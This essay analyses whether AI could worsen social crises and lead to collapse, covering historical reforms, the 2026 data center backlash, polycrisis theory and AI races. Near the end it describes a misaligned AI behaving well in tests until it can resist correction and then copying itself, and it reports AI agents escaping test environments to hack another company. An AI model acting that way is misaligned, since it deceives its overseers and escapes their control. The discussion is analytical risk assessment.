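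Tax records seem to contradict a later policy brief in which Hoyer, Francois and colleagues write that the reforms reduced inequality fairly quickly. The richest 1% received nearly a quarter of national income in 1928, and their share did not fall lastingly until the Great Depression and the Second World War. The early reforms may still have reduced unrest by making work safer and showing workers that the government would sometimes take their side.

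### Shared conditions and hidden costs

In all four societies, some powerful people accepted a loss of money or privilege while the state could still carry out reforms that dealt with several grievances at once. Later governments in England and the United States kept adding to these reforms for decades, whereas later leaders in Rome and Russia undid or failed to enforce many of them.

State finances probably mattered, since Russia had the most strained finances of the four and the shortest relief. This fits the theory that reform becomes harder once the state is short of money, but the evidence on state finances is shaky. The article calls fiscal distress in England minor, while the brief describes British debt in the same period as "skyrocketing". The debt peaked at about twice GDP soon after the Napoleonic Wars and then fell relative to GDP.

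Other people suffered for much of this stability. Rome settled its citizens on land taken from its neighbors. Millions of people left Britain, many for Canada and Australia, with catastrophic results for the people already living there. The American laws of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and a large share of Black workers held those jobs. All four governments also used force against protesters, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm came from reform and how much from fear.

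Most governments today can't relieve a surplus of ambitious graduates by sending them to conquered land. Emigration can still help, as it did in Poland after the country joined the European Union, but only if jobs are better somewhere else. AI could make emigration less useful by reducing demand for the same professions in many countries at once.

### Why four successes do not show what works

Hoyer and colleagues say they chose these cases to illustrate how societies averted the worst outcomes. To learn whether reform works, researchers also need to know how often societies reformed and had a severe crisis anyway. Suppose, for example, that 20 strained societies reform early and eight of them avoid a severe crisis, while 80 do not reform and 32 of them avoid one. The success rate is 40% in both groups, so reform made no difference. A historian could still pick four of the eight successful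 reformers and give a convincing account of how reform averted a crisis in each.

Failed reforms are easy to find. After 1901, China's Qing court abolished the old examinations and created provincial assemblies, but many assembly members then backed the revolution that ended the dynasty. Other societies had mild crises without major reforms. One example in the article is a succession dispute among the Inca in the late 15th century, which barely affected life outside the ruling families.

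Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that the four societies may also have been under less pressure to begin with. They did not calculate a Political Stress Index for every case. They also describe competition within England's elite as just as important as class conflict in one passage, but as mostly absent in another.

The brief presents Egypt's Mamluk rulers as a warning, but they are weak evidence that refusing to reform leads to a quick collapse. It describes how they built monuments during the plague instead of helping the population, and reports that their empire collapsed "not long after" civil war and the murder of a sultan. Egypt's economy did decline, but the Mamluks ruled until 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived.

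The four cases show that strained societies can reform without a revolution, but not how likely a reform is to succeed. Peaceful reform seems unusual, since reforms in CrisisDB were far more common after revolutions than after other crises.

### Whether AI scenarios leave out resistance

Reform and resistance play a much smaller part in accounts of gradual AI catastrophe. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat people almost as onlookers. He says their scenarios include only feedback that reinforces risk, and he thinks a smooth slide toward disempowerment is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. He also points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the machine breakers of the 19th century.

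Kasirzadeh mentions negative feedback that can contain an escalating process, and her diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. In her scenario, people resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She also considers a basic income, which fails in the scenario because of political constraints and companies' resistance to the taxes needed to fund it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. They also argue that people would not necessarily notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing people would use some of the profits to influence politics and public opinion.

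Both scenarios include resistance, but Jedlička is right that neither examines closely how strong it might become. Much depends on timing, because strikes and votes are powerful while employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, as they still do in 2026. People could change how companies and governments use AI if they react now, but if they wait until AI does most of the work, the argument by Kulveit and colleagues becomes much stronger. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since societies' recovery from past technological shocks doesn't guarantee that they will recover from this one.

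### Conflict over AI that does not exist yet

Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He calls the result a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

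Public resistance to AI could prevent a crisis if it led governments to limit dangerous systems. It could also cause harm. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. If opponents attacked data centers and the government responded by banning protests, the country would have a new political conflict without any reduction in unemployment.

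Existing distrust could make this worse, because people who already think their leaders are corrupt will be quicker to believe those leaders plan to abandon them. AI could then amplify a weakness even if its abilities disappointed. However, Jedlička does not say how much redirection counts as a social singularity, so it would be hard to tell whether one had begun.

### Public reaction in 2026

Many Americans are already worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view, while only 8% said development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Nobody has experienced that threat, so this part of the reaction must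 come from expectations, as Jedlička suggests.

People are now directing their anger at data centers, which are closer to where they live. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) cites a March Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Wholesale electricity prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years, though household bills rise more slowly because they also cover power lines and other costs. People still have a reasonable complaint, since Cornell researchers found that data center operators paid only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth.

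Merino's *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (2026) described local votes in November's midterm elections on banning or restricting data centers. The industry lost 40 of the 41. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) also reports sweeping victories for Democrats who had campaigned on the issue. An unpopular war also hurt the Republicans, so these victories don't show that data centers decided the elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

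State politicians had started to respond before the elections. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new bills on data centers in 12 months. The share that offered developers new or larger incentives fell from about 32% in an earlier count to 11%. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but one person's way of classifying them is unlikely to explain a shift that large.

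In June, however, Collins (2026) reported in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* that state restrictions were struggling to pass, while towns and local councils were winning their fights. Since then, New York's Democratic governor has frozen permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year, and Texas's Republican governor has halted new grid connections until an audit is complete. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a stricter bill was on its way to New York's governor in early December.

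### Reaction and effective reform

These measures show that American voters can still change decisions about AI without violence, though the measures may not reduce the pressures on society.

Suppose data centers require $100 million of new grid equipment. At the Cornell rate, their operators pay $38 million and someone else, usually other customers, pays $62 million. A rule that made operators pay the full amount would remove the cause of the complaint. A freeze on permits prevents some future costs, but it does not refund earlier ones, and developers may simply build in another state. It also reduces construction jobs, which is why many building unions oppose freezes.

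Congress has moved only slightly toward the first kind of measure. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), but regulators could still reject the idea.

Even a perfect electricity rule would not help graduates start careers or reduce government debt. People can win a dispute over a data center while these larger pressures keep building. The dispute may still be useful if it leads to broader reforms, as protests over particular grievances did in England, though that took decades.

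Some politicians and AI companies want to slow AI itself. Gioino quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for a pause on advanced AI development, while Senator Bernie Sanders prefers "democratic oversight". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He instead proposes outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

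A wait of that length could give testers time to find dangerous behavior, but it would do little for workers or public finances, because retraining an accountant takes a year or more and a major tax reform can take several. A longer pause would give society more time to adapt but delay economic growth that could reduce debt, and it might fail if other countries carried on. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills, so for now they can do more to investigate AI companies than to regulate them.

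### Measures that help however AI develops

Because nobody knows how quickly AI will replace workers, the safest reforms are those that would also help in an ordinary recession or an epidemic.

Income support is one brake on a crisis. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) examined European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found more unrest when governments cut spending, while tax increases had little effect. This suggests that an indebted government should be careful about cutting benefits to balance its budget. It is also a reason to prefer benefits that expand automatically when unemployment rises, because they don't depend on a divided parliament acting in time.

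Ordinary unemployment benefits are less useful to people who find a worse job, which seems to be the more common problem for graduates. Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a person's old and new wages. An American program offered it to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. But new graduates have no old wage to insure, so they would need something else, such as subsidized first jobs.

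A broader tax base would pay for this support if wages became a smaller part of the economy. The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would also help countries with aging populations and shrinking workforces. These taxes take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn, so a government would need to return some of the money to those households.

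Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue and redistributing it, despite their concern that citizens would come to depend on the state. Alaska has similarly redistributed oil revenue since 1982, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on it. The dividend is popular and has lasted for decades, but its size depends on the state's politicians, who since 2016 have repeatedly paid less than the original formula would give.

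Political participation is therefore important for protecting the other reforms. People who depend on public payments need votes, organizations and courts to defend those payments. Governments can also ask citizens to help resolve disputes that parties can't settle. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to study its ban on abortion, and they recommended ending it. In 2018 voters agreed by about two to one, settling a question that had divided Irish politics for decades.

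### Using AI to deliver reforms

AI could make some of these measures cheaper. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send money to the country's poorest people but had no up-to-date list of who they were. Researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this method left out 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than choosing recipients by region would have. It would still have missed more eligible people than a complete national register, so it is most useful where a government has poor records and little time.

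AI may also help people reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) had a model write statements meant to satisfy small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The gain over human mediators was modest, but a model could mediate for thousands of groups at once.

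Automation can also make a benefit system harm the people it should help. From 2015, Australia used a simple automated calculation, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It assumed that they had earned the same amount every two weeks, although many had irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and conceded that the method was unlawful only in 2019, when a court case forced it to. More capable AI might have avoided that mistake, but people would still need a quick way to challenge wrong decisions, and overloaded courts can't provide one.

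## Whether an amplified crisis could become a global catastrophe

Reform can fail or come too late, as it did in Qing China. The harm then depends on how far the crisis goes, and people use "catastrophe" for outcomes of very different sizes.

| Outcome | Description | Past examples | What historians can learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest | Protests and riots, but the government keeps control | Chile in 2019 | A lot, because cases are common |
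| State breakdown | A government loses control of its country | Russia in 1917, Somalia in 1991 | A fair amount, mostly from premodern states |
| Global collapse | Central institutions fail in most of the world at about the same time | None | Only how smaller collapses worked |
| Permanent loss of humanity's prospects | People die out, or never regain control of their future | None | Very little |

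Nearly all the research on debt, blocked careers and frustrated elites concerns unrest and state breakdown. If AI caused 20 extra crises over the next few decades and 5% of them ended in collapse, roughly the share in CrisisDB, one more society would collapse. That could be terrible for the people living there, but it would lead to global collapse only if the damage spread to most other countries. The loss would be permanent only if nobody could ever repair the damage.

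The lack of past examples is only mildly reassuring, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to notice.

### Who gained and who lost from past collapses

Past collapses were regional. When several kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades of 1200 BC, China's Shang dynasty survived. Many collapses were also slow. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes Luke Kemp's remark that the fall of Rome "may have barely been perceptible" to a peasant in Spain.

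Some people may even have gained, because rulers could no longer take their crops or enslave them. Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. According to the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*, he thinks the country was better off without it, despite the warlords who followed. But a famine soon killed more than 200,000 people, and many Somalis survived on foreign food aid and money from relatives abroad, which nobody could have sent in a global collapse.

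Skeletons also suggest that people grew taller after some empires fell, possibly because rulers were no longer taking their food. For Rome, Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk offer a competing explanation in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019). They found that diets improved under the empire even as people got shorter, and they attribute the loss of height to disease, which spread more easily when people lived close together and traded over long distances.

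### Kemp's argument about inequality

Kemp, who did most of the work on MOROS, sets out his theory of collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because they are large, violent and easier to bring down than they look. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes the three conditions that Kemp thinks allow Goliaths to grow. Rulers need resources they can see, store and seize, such as grain, and weapons that a small group can monopolize, such as bronze swords. Their subjects must also find it hard to leave.

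Kemp argues that the resulting inequality weakens the state, much as structural-demographic theory describes, and that a drought, invasion or epidemic can then bring it down. Kemp departs from the theory by treating inequality as the root of the other problems, including corruption and conflict within the elite.

Kemp's figures on how long states lasted give this theory only limited support. States lasted 326 years on average, but the largest lasted only 155. That suggests size does not protect a state. However, a huge empire is also harder to defend and govern than a small kingdom, and MOROS has no measure of inequality. Kemp also notes that Chinese emperors who took less from their subjects tended to reign longer, but the causation could run the other way, since an emperor facing a rebellion may have to raise taxes.

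In *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), a review in Peace Magazine, the academic Stephen Riggins praises the history in Kemp's book but argues that Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality. Otchere (2026), in *‘Goliath's Curse’*, calls Kemp's view of how states arose debatable.

### Why a modern collapse could be worse

Kemp does not think people today would benefit from a collapse. Most can't go back to growing their own food, and they depend on goods from distant countries. Governments also have nuclear weapons, which they might use as order broke down. In *Remember David* (2026), a review published by Resilience, the writer Chris Smaje agrees with Kemp that individual societies now collapse less often, while the risk of a cataclysmic global collapse is growing. When a modern state fails, its neighbors, creditors and aid agencies usually have reasons to support it, but they could not help if they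 were failing too.

Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20% to 50%. That range is a judgment, because there are no past global collapses from which to calculate a rate. Riggins thinks the weakest part of Kemp's book is the part about the future. He points out that Kemp calls the modern world "simply an intensification of the past" but contradicts this elsewhere. The contradiction matters because the more the modern world differs from ancient empires, the less we can learn about its future from their history.

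Kemp counts AI among the new dangers, along with nuclear weapons and climate change. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports a talk in April 2026 in which he argued that, without stronger checks, AI is more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them. He proposed that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions that private companies now make. Otchere's complaint that he offers no way forward is therefore too harsh, though nobody has shown that such juries could keep up with AI companies. Kemp's warning about AI is a prediction and does not follow from his data on ancient states.

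### How crises spread from one system to another

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, explain how local problems could add up to a global crisis. Stresses build slowly within a system, such as finance or food production, and the system fails when stress exceeds its capacity to cope:

stress / coping capacity > 1

Suppose a country has a stress of 80 and a coping capacity of 100 (invented figures). If AI raises the stress to 90, the ratio of stress to capacity is 0.90. If it instead lowers the capacity to 85, the ratio is 0.94. If it does both, the ratio is 1.06, and the country has a crisis that neither change would have caused alone. Nobody has reliable units for either quantity, so the ratio is useful for thinking about a crisis but not for predicting one.

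When one system fails, the damage can spread to other systems connected to it. The main example in *Synchronous failure* is the 2008 financial crisis. Oil rose from about $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 by the middle of the year. Many Americans had borrowed heavily to buy houses far from their jobs, and in June gasoline passed $4 a gallon. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that the price of gasoline made these houses unaffordable, so more people defaulted and investments backed by their mortgages lost value. Banks around the world held these investments. After Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks could not tell which others were safe and stopped dealing with one another, and world trade collapsed.

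Oil prices can't have started the housing crisis, because American house prices had been falling since 2006, but they may have made it worse. Homer-Dixon and colleagues cite research on several American cities which found that house prices fell most, and foreclosures were most common, far from the city center.

Rising oil prices had a clearer effect on food prices. They raised the cost of fertilizer and farm machinery, and they encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. Grain stocks were already low, and Australia was in a long drought. Between 2006 and mid-2008, world food prices nearly doubled. Countries including India and Vietnam banned food exports to protect their own supplies. The bans pushed prices up further, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

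*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways crises can be connected. The same stress can weaken several systems, as expensive oil strained both households and farms. One crisis can set off another, as the banking crisis set off a collapse in trade. Two problems can also keep making each other worse, as high food prices and export bans did.

Some researchers define a global polycrisis as several entangled crises whose combined harm is different from, and usually greater than, the sum of their separate harms. The definition therefore includes something close to the amplifier claim. To show that the crises of 2008 fit this definition, researchers would have to estimate how much damage each crisis would have done alone.

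The events of 2008 are also evidence that a connected world can repair itself. Central banks supplied trillions of dollars, and major exporters of wheat and maize produced 25% to 30% more the following year. World output fell by less than 2% in 2009 and grew again in 2010. The recovery in food was incomplete. Prices rose above their 2008 level within three years and probably helped trigger the Arab Spring.

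Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that connections can speed up repairs, but they worry that a truly global crisis would leave no unaffected region to supply money, goods and knowledge for rebuilding. The 2008 crisis was not that severe, since China's economy grew by about 9% in 2009.

AI could help a crisis spread if many institutions relied on the same software. In a May 2026 article reposted by DebateUS, IMF staff warned that attackers using AI could exploit one flaw at many banks at once, because banks share software and service providers. They said specialized financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, but expected this protection to erode quickly.

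### When damage would be permanent

Even a global collapse might not be permanent. If 90% of people died, about 830 million would remain, slightly more than were alive in 1750. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. More than two billion people could still survive, with books, tools and large amounts of usable metal.

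In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survivors would probably rebuild, though he worries that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal. A lack of energy or fertile land could prevent recovery. Repeated disasters could too, if they came faster than people could rebuild, as plague outbreaks did in medieval Egypt.

The damage could also be permanent if a harmful new order became impossible to overthrow. Lawrence and colleagues picture a society as a ball resting in a basin. Stress makes the basin shallower, and a trigger then knocks the ball out. The crisis ends when the ball settles in the old basin or a new one, and the new one may be both stable and terrible. They point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering because they were stable. People eventually abolished most legal slavery and dismantled most colonial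 empires, but automated police and surveillance could make resistance much harder.

The accumulative hypothesis assumes, without support, that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in failed institutions and spreading wars, but people might rebuild a century later.

A collapse severe enough to end industrial society would also shut down the AI that helped to cause it, unless that AI could already maintain itself. AI systems need electricity, spare parts and advanced chips, and the factories that make these chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Gradual disempowerment seems a more plausible path to permanent loss because the factories and data centers would keep running.

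### Catastrophe in a healthy society

AI might also cause a catastrophe directly, rather than by worsening debt, distrust or blocked careers. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of this view, argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a powerful AI that did not care about people would kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends.

The argument is that developers train AI on examples and rewards but can't write its goals directly or inspect them afterwards. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence that an AI has the goals they intended, because an AI with other goals would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. If it then surpassed people at science, hacking and persuasion, it could make thousands of copies of itself and acquire money and equipment before anyone understood what it was doing.

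Low national debt and satisfied citizens would not change an AI's goals or make it easier to control. People who trusted their government and its technology companies might even hand over important decisions to AI sooner.

Bryant's *The Perfect Apocalypse* (2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped their restricted test environments and hacked into another company. The incident shows that agents can break out of the limits people set, but not that they could defeat humanity. Experts disagree about how likely such a defeat is. According to Bryant, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that David Krueger, who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless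 governments change course. These estimates are judgments, but even the lower one, if correct, would make direct catastrophe from AI one of the greatest dangers people face.

An engineered pathogen could also threaten a well-functioning society. Japan in the early 1990s was rich, peaceful and orderly, but a cult called Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists there and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Two years earlier, it had tried to spread anthrax and failed, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. AI could help such a group avoid mistakes like this. If the group released a contagious pathogen, ordinary travel would spread it, as happened with COVID-19, which reached 114 countries within about ten weeks of the first official report.

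An AI catastrophe could therefore happen without social weakness. A government that paid off its debts and found careers for its graduates would still need to prevent misaligned AI and engineered diseases.

### How the two paths could join

Social weaknesses could still make a direct catastrophe more likely. Bryant thinks rapid advances in AI have come "at a terrible time". The main concern is that strained or rival states might race to build AI, regulate it badly or respond too late when something goes wrong.

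The theory is clearest for racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show that hostility between developers can make them take more risks. In a simpler, invented example, two states are competing to build a very powerful AI. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If only one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises to 20%. A safe win is worth 100 points to the winner, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone.

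| Value to a state of a safe win by its rival | Expected value of being careful | Expected value of cutting corners | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 47.5 | 56.0 | Cut corners |
| 80 points | 85.5 | 78.8 | Be careful |

A state that considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster will cut corners. If both states do this, the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 20%, and each is back to a 50% chance of winning. Each can then expect only 40 points, less than if both had been careful.

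The Soviet biological weapons program is an example of rivalry creating this kind of danger. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, but it secretly expanded its program, partly because officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

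But rivalry does not always prevent cooperation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to a global campaign led by an American doctor. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Both superpowers wanted the disease gone, and neither gained an advantage from leaving it in poor countries. Cooperation on AI is harder because the same system can be both a danger to everyone and a military advantage to its owner.

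The evidence that strained societies are worse at regulating technology is weaker. Homer-Dixon and colleagues trace the lax oversight of banks before 2008 partly to a belief in deregulation that took hold during two decades of growth. Prosperity can make regulation seem unnecessary, and a frightening crisis can lead voters to demand more of it.

The best evidence on late responses comes from COVID-19. The study by Bollyky and colleagues that linked trust to fewer infections also found that official pandemic preparedness scores did not predict which countries would have fewer. This suggests that distrust could prevent even a well-equipped state from containing an engineered disease. The finding is less relevant to a misaligned AI, which officials might have to stop within hours and without much help from the public. Stable countries can also respond late. Australia, which is rich and has fairly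 low government debt, took three months to learn of the Medicare breach.

Strain on society could also reduce the direct danger from AI by slowing its development. An investment bust would leave companies with less money to train new models, a war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips, and angry voters have already blocked data centers. A delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. But companies short of money might cut safety research first, and a government that feared losing a war might take risks with AI that it would not take in peacetime.
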